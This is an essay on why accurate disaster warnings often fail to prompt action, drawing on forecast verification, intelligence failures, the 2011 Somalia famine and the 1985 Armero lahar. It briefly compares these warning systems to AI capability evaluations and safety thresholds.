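# Why accurate warnings often fail to trigger action, and what this means for AI risk indicators

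## What stands between a warning and an action?

An early warning system consists of the people, instruments and procedures that detect a developing danger and alert those who can act. Governments and aid agencies run such systems for floods, storms, eruptions, famines and epidemics, and intelligence services run similar ones for military attacks. Many of these systems now predict well, yet people still die in disasters that someone correctly forecast. A volcanic mudflow buried the Colombian town of Armero in 1985 after scientists had pointed to the danger, and Somalia's 2011 famine followed nearly a year of increasingly urgent bulletins, as Bailey (2012) recounts in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*. The problem now matters for artificial intelligence too, because some AI companies have published lists of warning signs and promised to respond if they appear.

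*Early warning system* (UNDRR, 2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations disaster office, lists four elements of such a system: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. Only the first two concern the forecast, but a failure in any of the four can cause the whole system to fail.

### A river gauge above a town

A fictional town sits on a river, with a water gauge upstream. When the river passes five metres at the gauge, water reaches the low streets about six hours later. Five metres is the threshold, the value of an indicator at which people have agreed to respond in a stated way. Six hours is the lead time, the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. One night the river passes five metres at ten o'clock.

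Detection can fail even when a river sensor works, because its radio link may be down. If the reading does get through, a duty hydrologist has to judge whether the river is really that high or a branch has jammed the float. Mileti and Peek (2000) describe a similar series of judgements at nuclear power plants. Plant staff decide whether a threat is significant and then whom to notify. The officials they reach decide whom else to involve, whether to warn the public, by what means, and what to tell people to do. At each of these points, someone can delay a correct reading by waiting for a second opinion.

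Suppose the hydrologist believes the gauge and writes to the mayor's office: "Stage 5.1 m, rising." The message is accurate but useless to a deputy mayor who has never heard of the five-metre mark. *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a National Academies review of several decades of American research, reports that people are more likely to act on a public warning when it covers what to do, by when, where the danger is, what the hazard can do to them, and who is issuing the warning. Someone also has to take responsibility for the message after it is sent. Bailey, who interviewed 30 people at donors, aid agencies and early warning bodies, found that country staff may consider their duty done once they have forwarded an email, even though the potential decision-makers at headquarters might be getting a hundred emails a day.

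Sending a warning does not ensure that people receive it. Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, point out that people must receive a warning, pay attention to it and understand it before they can begin to decide what to do. In Saragosa, Texas, tornado warnings went out on an English-language radio station and missed residents who listened to Spanish-language stations. Along parts of the Oregon coast, mountains block the government's weather radio signal.

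Even people who understand a warning rarely act on it immediately. They call a neighbour, look out of the window or wait for their children to come home. Researchers call the checking "milling", and the National Academies report that it happens whatever the hazard, the source or the technology. Panic is rare. Lindell and Perry conclude that bad responses come more often from inadequate information than from faulty reasoning. The river town also needs two decisions, the mayor's and then each household's, because most households will wait for an evacuation order. The mayor has to consider what evacuating would cost if the flood never reaches the houses. How certain the mayor should be before ordering an evacuation depends on how that cost compares with the loss it would prevent.

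Next, people need the means to act. A family without a car needs a bus, and someone must have opened a shelter. The last step is the protective action itself, which people can also get wrong, for instance by leaving on the road that floods first.

A town can flood before everyone is out even if no step fails outright. Suppose a river gauge gives six hours' warning of water that will arrive at four. The hydrologist takes an hour to rule out a jammed float and another half hour to reach the mayor. The mayor watches further readings for two hours and orders the evacuation at half past one. Households mill for an hour, and clearing the low streets takes two hours more, so the evacuation ends half an hour after the water arrives. The warning was right and everybody behaved more or less reasonably, but the residents needed three hours and had only two and a half left when the order came.

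### Hits, misses and false alarms

Forecasters score warnings in a two-by-two table, with warnings in the rows and events in the columns. A well-known example comes from Sergeant John Finley, who in the 1880s forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in 18 regions of the United States. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) analyzes his totals.

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
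|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) |
| **Finley forecast no tornado** | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct rejections) |

A miss is a harmful event that no warning preceded, and a false alarm is a warning that no harmful event followed. Finley announced that his tornado forecasts were 96.6 per cent correct. A critic named Gilbert replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been 98.2 per cent correct. Overall accuracy therefore tells us very little about forecasts of rare dangers. It's more useful to know that Finley caught 28 of 51 tornadoes, a hit rate of 55 per cent, and that 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms. Chance would have given him about two hits, so he did have some skill. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts*, a guide for weather forecasters, calls that 72 per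 cent the false alarm ratio. The false alarm rate divides the same 72 by all 2,752 occasions without a tornado and comes to under 3 per cent, so confusing the two measures can make the same forecaster look very bad or very good.

The table scores only the forecast, not the response. If a mayor fails to act on a correct flood warning and people drown, the forecast still counts as a hit, just as it would if everyone had been evacuated. Most of the famous ignored warnings are hits in this sense, so forecast scores can improve without reducing deaths.

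The table can also count a successful warning as a false alarm. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because the defenders mobilise, the prediction looks false. The political scientist Richard Betts (1978) describes this paradox in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, drawing on the historian Avi Shlaim. People who forecast a famine may likewise look like alarmists if prompt aid prevents it. A flood warning that leads to an evacuation doesn't have this problem, because the flood still comes.

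### Would better information help?

The most popular metaphor in the study of warning, signals and noise, comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). American officials in 1941 had plenty of signals of a Japanese attack, but they also had a great deal of noise, meaning reports that were irrelevant or pointed somewhere else. The two were easy to tell apart only after the attack. In the river town, this would be a failure of assessment. Collecting more reports might not fix it, since that also brings in more noise. Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to the book, saw the danger in "a poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for familiar threats at the expense of likely ones.

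Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, are more hopeful about analysis. In their model, the Japanese fleet's radio silence before Pearl Harbor was a clue, and even a low probability of attack deserved attention because the consequences were so large. That may be right, though it's easier to know which silence to model after the attack has happened.

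Betts expected much less from better analysis. He argued that evidence of a coming attack is inherently ambiguous, and that the major failures come mainly from leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Reforms tend to replace one error with another, as two examples in his footnotes illustrate. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision makers relied too heavily on the latest raw reports and neglected refined analysis. Before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, people made the opposite error and disregarded raw indicators because the finished analysis made war look unlikely. A rule against relying on raw reports would have encouraged the 1973 error. Leaders are also short of time. Betts recalled that even as a junior staff member of the US National Security Council, he never managed to read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

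Famine is a useful comparison because a drought, unlike a fleet, can't be concealed. *Famine Early Warning and Response* (Buchanan-Smith and Davies, 1995) traces what happened to warnings during the 1990–91 drought in Ethiopia, Sudan, Chad, Mali and the Turkana district of northern Kenya. Its opening chapter, *The Missing Link*, sorts the reasons warnings go unused into four groups: the information itself, the institutions around it, the wider politics, and logistics. Institutions and politics were the most important of these.

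In an earlier *Food Security* article on the same research, Buchanan-Smith, Davies and Petty (1994) rated the predictive ability of all five warning systems as "medium", so prediction can hardly explain why the responses differed. In Ethiopia, Sudan and Chad, most relief arrived after the hungry season. Chad's food aid came twelve months after the recommendation for relief and coincided with a bumper harvest. In Turkana, by contrast, officials acted when only the environmental indicators had worsened, before people's own condition had. Turkana had a contingency plan and Mali had a national food reserve, but Ethiopia, Sudan and Chad had no response arranged in advance.

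The most telling comparison is between Chad and Mali. Both had plenty of information, adequate relations with donors and no war blocking relief, but only Mali had a response ready. The comparison is imperfect because Mali's warning system was also more developed. Having a plan did not guarantee action. The Turkana system worked less well in 1992, when the political climate was less favourable. In Sudan, the government would not admit the scale of the shortage, donors did not trust the government, and planning stalled for months.

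Buchanan-Smith and colleagues concluded that information, however accurate and timely, "can only oil the wheels" of a decision. They noticed that asking for more information can be a way to delay the decision, because a reluctant official can always demand to know exactly who is at risk and why. They also compared famine warning with market intelligence, where a trading house that ignores good intelligence loses its own money. The people who starve when officials ignore a famine warning did not commission the system and have little say over what anyone does with it.

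The three accounts give different advice. Wohlstetter's suggests sorting information better and imagining more kinds of danger. Betts would expect this to bring modest gains and new errors. Buchanan-Smith and Davies would keep the warning systems but focus next on improving the response. Some of this disagreement comes from their subject matter, since an enemy's plans are hidden in a way that a failed harvest is not. It also depends on which step between warning and action is considered. The research on households suggests that a clear message changes what residents do, but a donor with political reasons to wait can do so even when the data are excellent.

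### The warnings nobody remembers

Much of the writing on ignored warnings starts from a disaster and works backwards to find someone who predicted it, and there nearly always is someone. This creates a selection problem, because it covers only the table's column of events that happened. Someone who studied only the 51 tornadoes would see the 28 correct forecasts but not the 72 false alarms, and might well conclude that people should take cover whenever Finley forecast a tornado.

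Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Each year worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it. He "was only wrong twice," about the two world wars. A historian of either war would find the colleagues' warnings and his refusal to listen, but would probably leave out the decades in which he was right.

The Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when the attack came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May. He complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers, and in October, when he was right, he failed to persuade his colleagues. An account that starts in October shows officials ignoring a warning but leaves out the earlier false alarm, which helps explain why they ignored it.

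Hindsight bias is another problem. Once people know how events turned out, they judge the outcome to have been more predictable than it was, and the one correct memo is easier to pick out than it was among all the others at the time. The famine research is less exposed to these problems than most because it compared five places in one drought year, including some that did well.

Starting from disasters also leaves out the warnings that worked, because successful evacuations are rarely investigated in much depth. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, stated in October 2025, on the page of the United Nations' *Early Warnings for All* initiative, that disaster mortality is at least six times lower in countries with good early warning systems. Those countries probably also have better roads, houses and hospitals, which would explain part of the gap. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile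 with the idea that people generally ignore warnings.

An ignored warning should be judged by what people knew at the time. It should have specified a place, a danger and a rough date, left enough time for some protective action to work, and reached someone able to act. A call telling the mayor that water will reach the low streets at four o'clock meets these criteria. A memo predicting that the river will flood one of these years is too vague, and a precise forecast fails if it never reaches anyone who can order an evacuation. The warnings about Armero and Somalia should be held to the same criteria before anyone blames the people who received them. It also helps to ask how many similar warnings had not been followed by a disaster.

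### Gauges for AI

In AI, the equivalent of the river gauge is a newer instrument, the capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something specified, such as help somebody make a weapon. The equivalent of the five-metre mark is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has called for stronger safeguards. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. They link thresholds to safeguards in published policies called safety frameworks. The comparison with the river is imperfect because the company that runs the evaluation is often the one that would have to pay for the safeguards.

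## Why did eleven months of warnings not prevent the 2011 famine in Somalia?

Somali farmers and herders depend on two rainy seasons, the *gu* from April to June and the *deyr* from October to December. Two organisations track how the rains affect the food supply: the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, and the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit for Somalia (FSNAU), which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) manages. In the middle of 2010, the gu rains had been exceptional and fewer people were short of food, but a year later the UN declared a famine.

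### The warnings and the money

*2011 famine in South Somalia*, by Nur, Busili and colleagues from FSNAU's own nutrition team, lists the warnings by date. In August 2010 FSNAU cautioned that the gains could easily reverse because the outlook for the next rains was poor. FEWS NET issued an alert about La Niña, a weather pattern that tends to bring drought to the Horn of Africa. On 2 November FEWS NET advised that supporting people's livelihoods in advance could soften the effects, and by the end of that month the deyr rains were visibly failing. In February 2011 FSNAU (2011) estimated that 2.4 million Somalis needed aid, almost a third of the population and 20 per cent more than before.

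The famine warning came on 15 March 2011, in FEWS NET's *Below-average March to May rains forecast in the Eastern Horn*. The most likely scenario was that the coming rains would reach 60 to 80 per cent of average. FEWS NET considered localised famine possible in the southern cropping areas of Juba and Hiran if rainfall was below 50 per cent of average. On 20 July, 127 days later, the UN declared famine in different regions, Lower Shabelle and part of Bakool. More declarations followed in August and September.

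The best-known warning was conditional and named the wrong districts. It was still a fairly good warning, because it identified the right danger, the right part of the country and roughly the right months. Its advice also didn't depend much on the rainfall forecast, so an official who distrusted the forecast still had good reason to act. The analysts wrote that food security would stay critical until at least May or June even if the rains were average, that existing aid was too small for the hunger people were already suffering, and that planning for a major crisis should begin immediately.

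The warnings then became more severe. FEWS NET's *Somalia Food Security Outlook April to September 2011* (2011) described conditions as worse than analysts had expected in January, because the gu rains were late. In June FSNAU reported record food prices after two poor rainy seasons. Between August 2010 and the famine declaration, the two organisations produced 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to donors and aid agencies, according to their own count, cited by Bailey.

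Donors had given $309 million to the UN's joint appeal for Somalia by 20 July 2011, when the UN declared a famine. By 20 August the total had more than doubled, to $625 million. The agencies hadn't increased their appeal during the spring either, as the warning bulletins continued.

### Counting the dead

Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, estimated that the crisis killed 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, about 133,000 of them children under five. In Lower Shabelle, the worst-hit region, it killed 9 per cent of the population and nearly 18 per cent of children under five.

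The estimated 258,000 deaths are excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number that would have occurred without the crisis. The calculation subtracts a baseline death rate from the actual one and multiplies the difference by the population. Somalia doesn't register deaths systematically, so Checchi and Robinson used about 200 household surveys and filled the gaps with a statistical model that predicted death rates from factors such as armed conflict, epidemics, the presence of aid and the amount of grain a day's wage would buy. The statistical margin is narrow, from 244,000 to 273,000, but the choice of baseline matters far more. Two other baselines, which the researchers trusted less, lower the bottom of the range to 143,000.

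Deaths began to exceed normal levels in October 2010 on the preferred baseline, and in December on the other two. Few surveys covered those months, so the estimate of this early rise comes mostly from the model. From May 2011 there were more than 20,000 excess deaths a month, which means more than 40,000 in May and June, before anyone had declared a famine.

### What a famine declaration measures

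The UN's declaration relied on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale that aid agencies, donors and early warning bodies share. Phase 1 is minimal food insecurity and phase 5 includes famine. As FEWS NET (2024) sets out the criteria, an area is in famine when three things are true of it:

- at least 20 per cent of the population faces an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished;
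- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In a district of 100,000 people, that death rate means 20 deaths a day. Checchi and Robinson put the normal rate in southern and central Somalia at between five and eight a day for a population that size. Surveyors measure the rate by asking households who has died over roughly the past three months. If the district has been exactly at the threshold for that long, about 1,800 people have died by the time the surveyors finish. Many Somali districts were well above the threshold. In July 2011 the death rate among riverside farmers in Lower Shabelle was 6.12 per 10,000 a day, three times the threshold, and 58 per cent of children in the farming and herding areas of Bay were acutely malnourished.

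A famine declaration therefore confirms a disaster that is well under way, and aid agencies still need time to respond. Bailey cites agencies working with herders in the Horn that typically took three to five months to start a response, although they found that preparing in advance could cut this to weeks or even days. At three to five months, a response that started from nothing on 20 July would have reached people between late October and late December. Checchi and Robinson estimate that the death rate had peaked months earlier, around June and July.

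The IPC was meant to prompt action before phase 5. Its guidance for phase 3 is to protect livelihoods and reduce malnutrition, and for phase 4 to save lives. Yet Checchi and Robinson concluded that aid arrived on an appreciable scale only after deaths and malnutrition had reached phase 5 levels. Part of the reason was that much of Somalia exceeded the lower thresholds even in ordinary years. One aid worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". Donors looking at that map in early 2011 would have struggled to tell a bad year from a catastrophic one.

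Analysts can also project a famine before it happens, and FEWS NET now sends projections as well as declarations to a Famine Review Committee. A projection gives officials something to respond to before people die. The common scale did help in 2011, because nobody wasted time arguing about whether the emergency was a famine, as people had in earlier ones.

### Why did officials wait?

Poor information is the easiest to rule out here of the four kinds of reason that Buchanan-Smith and Davies gave for unused warnings. Chris Hillbruner of FEWS NET and Grainne Moloney of FSNAU describe the warnings as notable for their timeliness, quantity and quality in their 2012 article, *When early warning is not enough*. They conclude that preventable food emergencies will probably continue, however good the warnings are, unless someone has an incentive to act early. They were assessing their own organisations'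 work, but Bailey, who had no such stake, reached much the same view.

Bailey gives the fullest account of what people inside the system were thinking, drawing on 30 interviews and a two-day expert workshop in April 2012. These sources are decent evidence of how the organisations work, but weaker evidence of why a particular official did nothing in April 2011, because the interviewees were speaking after the event and many worked for organisations that had been late. One interviewee complained that agencies kept no paper trail, which made it impossible to establish who had made a decision or whether anyone had. Some of the explanations can still be checked against the dates, or against what happened in Kenya and Ethiopia, where the same drought struck.

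Fear of wasting money discouraged donor officials from acting early. An official who funds aid for a crisis that never comes has made a traceable mistake with taxpayers' money, while one who funds it late shares the blame with every other donor. An agency worker told Bailey that asking for early funds meant asking officials "to put their jobs on the line". Officials also get little reward for success, because a famine averted can look like a false alarm. This helps to explain why donors wanted figures for deaths and malnutrition, which arrive last, and cared less about earlier signs such as failed rains and food prices. One donor called FEWS NET's February warning "not useful to unlock resources".

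The fear of acting on a false alarm looks misplaced financially. Bailey used a study for the British aid ministry to compare the costs of early and late action in a drought. In Wajir, in northern Kenya, early action would cost about $85 million and an emergency response $257 million. In southern Ethiopia, the figures were $209 million and $1,614 million. Donors could have acted early on three false alarms in Wajir, or nearly eight in southern Ethiopia, for the cost of one late response. These are modelled estimates for places that aid workers could reach, so the ratio may well have been less favourable to early action in southern Somalia. Average savings over several droughts also don't protect an official whose career is at risk from one false alarm.

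Country staff were supposed to raise the alarm and headquarters was supposed to decide whether to respond, but in some agencies nobody could name the person who made that decision. At one agency, staff held back because they thought an emergency response would put them over budget. They didn't know that the agency had a funding arrangement for this situation. The joint appeal followed the UN's annual planning calendar, and agencies had only just finished negotiating it when the warnings became urgent in early 2011. Reopening it meant another round of negotiation. One interviewee thought that launching a new appeal when the old one was only 35 per cent funded "would have looked ridiculous". The agencies therefore kept their request low because donors weren't giving, which left donors with no larger request to respond to.

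Bailey reports that agencies in Kenya gave hope for better rains as one of their main reasons for delay, and that agencies in Somalia also decided to carry on and hope for a decent season. A 2012 joint briefing by Oxfam and Save the Children likewise found that the full response in the region came only after the rains had failed for a second time. Hoping for rain was understandable in August 2010, but it was much harder to defend after 15 March 2011, given what FEWS NET had written about average rains.

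All three habits delayed the response in Kenya and Ethiopia as well. They can't be the whole explanation, because only southern Somalia had a famine.

Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group that the US government had listed as a terrorist organisation, governed most of the worst-hit areas. US counter-terrorism law made it a crime to provide the group with materials or services, and an aid worker whose supplies ended up with al-Shabaab risked up to 15 years in prison. Funding for southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mostly because of cuts in American aid. Much of that decline came before the first drought warning, so uncertainty about the forecast can't explain it. The US government partly relaxed its restrictions after the famine declaration. The declaration didn't make al-Shabaab less likely to steal food, which suggests that the government acted because doing nothing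 had become more politically damaging. Some people suspect that donors deliberately withheld aid to weaken al-Shabaab, which Bailey calls troubling but unproven.

The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's main food aid agency, withdrew from southern and central Somalia in January 2010, seven months before the first warning. Armed groups had repeatedly attacked its staff, and UN monitors had found that some of its food was going to al-Shabaab. Al-Shabaab then banned it from returning. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) points out that the agency responsible for providing food as a last resort was therefore absent from the places most at risk, and that the other agencies never made a joint plan to replace it. Al-Shabaab banned another 16 organisations in November 2011, four months after the famine was declared, so that ban can't explain what happened in the spring, although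 it is sometimes cited as a reason for the failure.

Seal and Bailey consider the war the main factor that turned a food crisis into a famine, and the comparison with Kenya and Ethiopia supports this view. The bureaucratic habits explain why aid tends to be late almost everywhere. In southern Somalia, it came late to people who had already lost much of their usual aid because of the war and the donors' response to it.

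Bailey's follow-up report, *Managing Famine Risk* (2013), describes delay as an often rational political strategy, since a government may expect another donor to pay or may fear criticism for waste. The report also notes that several months' notice allows decisive early action but gives everyone time to pass the problem to someone else.

### What could earlier money have bought?

Seal and Bailey list five things that aid agencies need to respond to a warning: a presence in the area, access to the people in need, enough money, the capacity to run programmes, and legal protection. If donors had sent the extra $316 million in April, it could have helped with capacity, but it would not have lifted al-Shabaab's ban on WFP or changed American criminal law.

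Some agencies could have used donors' money in al-Shabaab's territory. Médecins Sans Frontières, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Somali Red Crescent and several Islamic charities had permission to work there before and during the famine, with some restrictions. They worked largely outside the UN's coordination system, so donors would have had to go around their usual channels to fund them.

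High food prices were also much of the problem. FEWS NET noted in March that food was generally available in the region, but sorghum in the southern town of Baidoa cost 130 per cent more than a year earlier. Where traders are still selling food, agencies can give people cash instead of sending convoys through hostile territory. Agencies could have decided in April whether to hand out cash or food, but they spent a long time arguing and agreed on cash only when the famine declaration forced a decision. Evaluations that Bailey cites suggest that the cash worked.

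Treatment grew only modestly after famine was declared. Nur and colleagues report that centres for severely malnourished children were reaching 7,500 a month in early 2011 and 9,000 a month in August. They estimated that 190,000 Somali children were severely malnourished. Even with donors paying attention, the centres could not reach most of these children.

It is also hard to tell how much the late aid achieved. Deaths fell quickly at the end of 2011, but the deyr rains that year were above average and the harvest recovered. Checchi and Robinson found the speed of the decline difficult to explain. In their model, low purchasing power and a lack of aid together were associated with a larger increase in death rates than the sum of their separate effects. This suggests that aid matters most when wages buy least, but it is only a correlation, and agencies may have been absent from places that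 were deadly for other reasons.

When the death toll came out, Philippe Lazzarini, then the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, said, "We could have done more before famine was declared," but added that access to the worst areas had been tremendously difficult (UN News, *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children*, 2013). Both points seem right. Earlier money would probably have saved a great many people, especially through the agencies that still had access. It is much less likely that it would have prevented famine in every district unless the US government had also relaxed its rules in the spring.

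### Two later droughts without a famine

Somalia's rains failed again in late 2016 and 2017, and in February 2017 the UN warned of another possible famine. Drought returned in 2022. In early 2023, IPC analysts projected that 6.6 million people, 39 per cent of the population, would be in phase 3 or worse between April and June. Neither drought led to a famine declaration, but people still died, and *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many.

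| | 2010–12 | 2017–19 | 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Period counted** | October 2010 to April 2012 | January 2017 to June 2019 | January 2022 to June 2024 |
| **Famine declared** | Yes | No | No |
| **Excess deaths** | 258,000 | 79,600 | 71,100 |
| **Statistical range** | 244,000 to 273,000 | 8,200 to 129,600 | 28,200 to 125,100 |
| **Children under five** | 133,000 | 49,000 | 64,500 |
| **Source** | Checchi and Robinson | Ouchtar and colleagues | Ouchtar and colleagues |

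The columns aren't strictly comparable. The figures for 2010–12 cover only southern and central Somalia, while the later ones cover the whole country, whose population was also growing fast. The ranges for the later droughts are very wide, and the estimate for 2022–24 rises to 104,700 with a different baseline. But the death rate never came close to its 2011 peak in either drought, and the later tolls are probably less than half the famine's.

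Ouchtar and colleagues' study can't show whether earlier aid explains why the 2017 drought turned out differently from the 2011 famine. They describe the 2017 response as more proactive than before, and they note that data, coordination and the timing of aid have all improved since the famine. But they had no reliable data on who received food, cash or health care, so they couldn't include aid in their model, and the droughts may have differed in severity. They also found that deaths rose a few months after the signs of crisis did, which suggests that those signs could leave time to act.

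Better warnings may not be enough to prevent mass deaths. Despite technical progress, two droughts five years apart each killed something like 70,000 or 80,000 people, most of them young children. "Famine averted" is a true description of both droughts, but it's easy to take it to mean that the response worked.

### The El Niño appeal of 2026

In 2026 forecasters again gave months of notice, this time of a very strong El Niño, the Pacific warming that brings drought to some regions and floods to others. *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not* (Roberts, 2026), from a newsletter on hunger, tracks the funding for the response. On 18 June FAO and WFP launched their first joint appeal for action ahead of this El Niño, asking for $202 million to protect 8.8 million people in 22 countries, or about $23 a person. By 25 September they had received about $40 million, a fifth of the total.

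In October, the UN's emergency fund released over $50 million for 11 countries, including Somalia, and the UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, called the following two weeks "the critical window to act". Oxfam counted about $450 million available worldwide to prepare for and respond to this El Niño. During the last comparable one, in 2015–16, donors gave about $2 billion of the $5 billion agencies requested. In March, the forecast triggered the release of $4 million arranged in advance for Honduras, but the plan covered at most 65,000 people. By September, the UN and its partners there were appealing for help for 538,000.

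It's too early to call this another Somalia, since much of the harm is expected in 2027 and some donors paid before it arrived. But the shortfall suggests that the problems of 2011 weren't limited to a country at war. An appeal covering 22 countries, including Honduras, was four-fifths unfunded after three months, which counter-terrorism law can hardly explain. Bailey's account of officials who wait for certainty fits better, and so does a simple lack of money.

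On 27 November, FAO and WFP named Somalia, Sudan, South Sudan, northern Nigeria and Yemen as the five places facing the gravest hunger. Conor Elliott, an FAO official, told Reuters that aid to those five fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2025, and that the cuts were also making it harder to collect data on how severe the hunger is (Schoenthaler, 2026, *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*). In 2011, analysts had that data from 18 surveys that FSNAU carried out in southern Somalia in a single month.

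## Why was Armero not evacuated before the 1985 mudflow?

Armero was a Colombian farming town of about 29,000 people below Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano that erupted on the night of 13 November 1985. The officials responsible for the town had a year to prepare for a possible disaster, but only about two hours to act once the mudflow was on its way, compared with the eleven months donors had to respond to the warnings about Somalia.

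### How a small eruption destroyed a town

*Eruption of the Nevado del Ruiz Volcano, Colombia, On 13 November 1985* (Naranjo, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 1986) describes the eruption as small, although its ash column rose 31 kilometres. It was deadly because hot ash and gas swept across the summit, cut channels into the ice cap and melted part of it. More than 90 per cent of the ice remained, according to the geologist Barry Voight, who worked on the volcano in the following months and wrote a long account of the disaster, *Cuenta regresiva a la catástrofe* (1996).

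The meltwater poured into steep river canyons, tore up soil, boulders and trees, and became a lahar, or volcanic mudflow. The National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991), by an American team that interviewed survivors and officials, puts its top speed at 45 kilometres an hour. The lahar left its canyon just over two kilometres above Armero and spread across the plain where the town stood. It killed about 22,000 people there, and another lahar killed about 1,800 around Chinchiná, on the other side of the mountain.

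Armero stood on the deposits of earlier lahars, or volcanic mudflows. One in 1845 killed about 1,000 people and crossed the site of the future town. Five years later, the Colombian naturalist Joaquín Acosta was astonished that villagers living on old mudflows had never suspected how the ground beneath them had formed. By 1985, nobody alive remembered a lahar. That year, Colombia's Civil Defense published a booklet on about a dozen natural hazards but left out volcanoes.

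### A year of unrest and a disputed map

People began to notice tremors and unusually strong gas vents in November 1984. In March 1985 John Tomblin, a seismologist at the UN's disaster relief office, advised the Colombian authorities to install seismographs, draw a hazard map and prepare an evacuation plan. Progress was slow. The region's only seismograph had broken in February, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) sent parts but no experts. In June Colombia's delegate to UNESCO, the UN's science agency, wrote home that the agency could provide volcanologists if the government formally asked. The letter resurfaced in August with a minister's note describing it as a plea for UNESCO to stop the volcano's reactivation.

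A steam explosion on 11 September dropped ash on the city of Manizales and ended most of the official doubt. INGEOMINAS, Colombia's geological institute, finished a preliminary hazard map on 7 October and a revised one on 10 November. The National Research Council's chapter *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness* recounts that both maps predicted an eruption would completely inundate Armero. An accompanying report put the chance that an eruption would cause catastrophic lahars at 100 per cent. The geologists were much less sure that the volcano would erupt. INGEOMINAS noted that earthquakes like those at Ruiz had accompanied large eruptions about a quarter of the time worldwide.

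Government officials called the October map too alarmist. Members of Congress complained that INGEOMINAS and Civil Defense might scare the public, and local officials also feared panic, but the National Research Council team found no evidence of panic. Still, a national newspaper printed a simplified version of the map on its front page on 9 October, and a brochure for Tolima, the department that included Armero, told readers to leave the riverbanks and stay high in the hills in case of mudflows.

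On 17 September, Armero's mayor reported that a landslide had dammed the river 12 kilometres upstream, and asked for an evacuation. INGEOMINAS judged that the dam would hold "under normal river conditions" and recommended draining the lake. Armero's leaders took this danger seriously, probably because a flood from a visible lake was easier to imagine than one from a mountaintop.

The hazard map identified the place and the danger precisely but gave no date, and a town can't stay empty indefinitely. The volcano's activity gave little indication of the date either. Voight found that seismic energy rose only slightly above its usual level before 13 November, whereas it had risen sharply before the September explosion. Geologists who climbed to the crater on 12 November saw no clear sign of an eruption.

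### 13 November, hour by hour

Accounts of the day of the mudflow contradict each other, and many of the people who could have settled the details died. The National Research Council's 1991 chapter on that day, *The Warning Period*, gives a sequence of events that the team believed was generally right but could not check in every detail. Voight also drew on the minutes of Tolima's emergency committee.

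Just after 3 p.m. a steam explosion sent up a black column of ash. Within about an hour, Civil Defense's regional director in Ibagué, the capital of Tolima, had heard about it. He contacted the regional head of INGEOMINAS, who considered the threat serious and recommended preparing to evacuate.

Ash began falling on Armero at about 5 p.m. Tolima's emergency committee had already scheduled a meeting in Ibagué for that hour, so most of the people who needed to coordinate were in one room. The committee asked the police to alert their stations to possible mudflows, and the Red Cross radioed its local branches. The instruction was to sound the alarm "if necessary", which left the decision to local staff. The committee then turned to its agenda, which included a larger meeting planned for 15 November.

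In Armero, meanwhile, the local radio station and the priest at the 6 p.m. mass were urging people to stay calm. PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability* recounts one survivor's memory of a fire crew driving through town at about six and telling everybody to stay at home. Staying indoors is reasonable advice for light ashfall but wrong for a mudflow.

A severe storm arrived at about seven. After the meeting, several committee members asked the Red Cross to prepare Armero and two other towns for evacuation. By one report, the Ibagué Red Cross radioed its Armero office at about 7:30 and ordered an evacuation. But Voight reports that at about the same time the Red Cross heard by radio that conditions in northern Tolima were returning to normal. The two reports are hard to reconcile, and a request to prepare may have become an order in the retelling. The National Research Council team could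 not confirm all the alerts that people said they had sent to Armero, and heard of no systematic effort to warn its residents. Voight found no evidence that residents ever received a specific official order.

The main eruption began at 9:08. Observers at a seismograph nine kilometres from the crater heard explosions and radioed Manizales. From about 9:30 the governor of Caldas, the neighbouring department, broadcast a red alert to riverside communities on commercial radio. At about 9:45 Civil Defense officials in the town of Murillo told the regional director in Ibagué that Ruiz had erupted. He tried to radio Armero to order an evacuation but could not get through. A river observer above the town reportedly could not either. Around 10:30 the director overheard officials in other towns telling Armero that an "avalanche" was coming. He also heard an official in Líbano advise a colleague in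 Armero to leave.

The lahar burst the landslide dam on its way to Armero, sending a wave of cold water ahead of the mud, and reached the town some time after 11 p.m. Radio Armero was playing cheerful music when the power failed. According to some interviewers, the mayor was on his ham radio, saying he did not think there was much danger, when the mud swept him away. Some families escaped because friends or relatives had telephoned to warn them, probably from Líbano, where people could hear the lahar passing.

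### What prevented an evacuation?

Armero had a written evacuation plan, but few people had seen it. Nobody had tested the regional plan with a drill. The meeting on 15 November was supposed to settle how local officials would pass a warning to residents and what instructions they would give.

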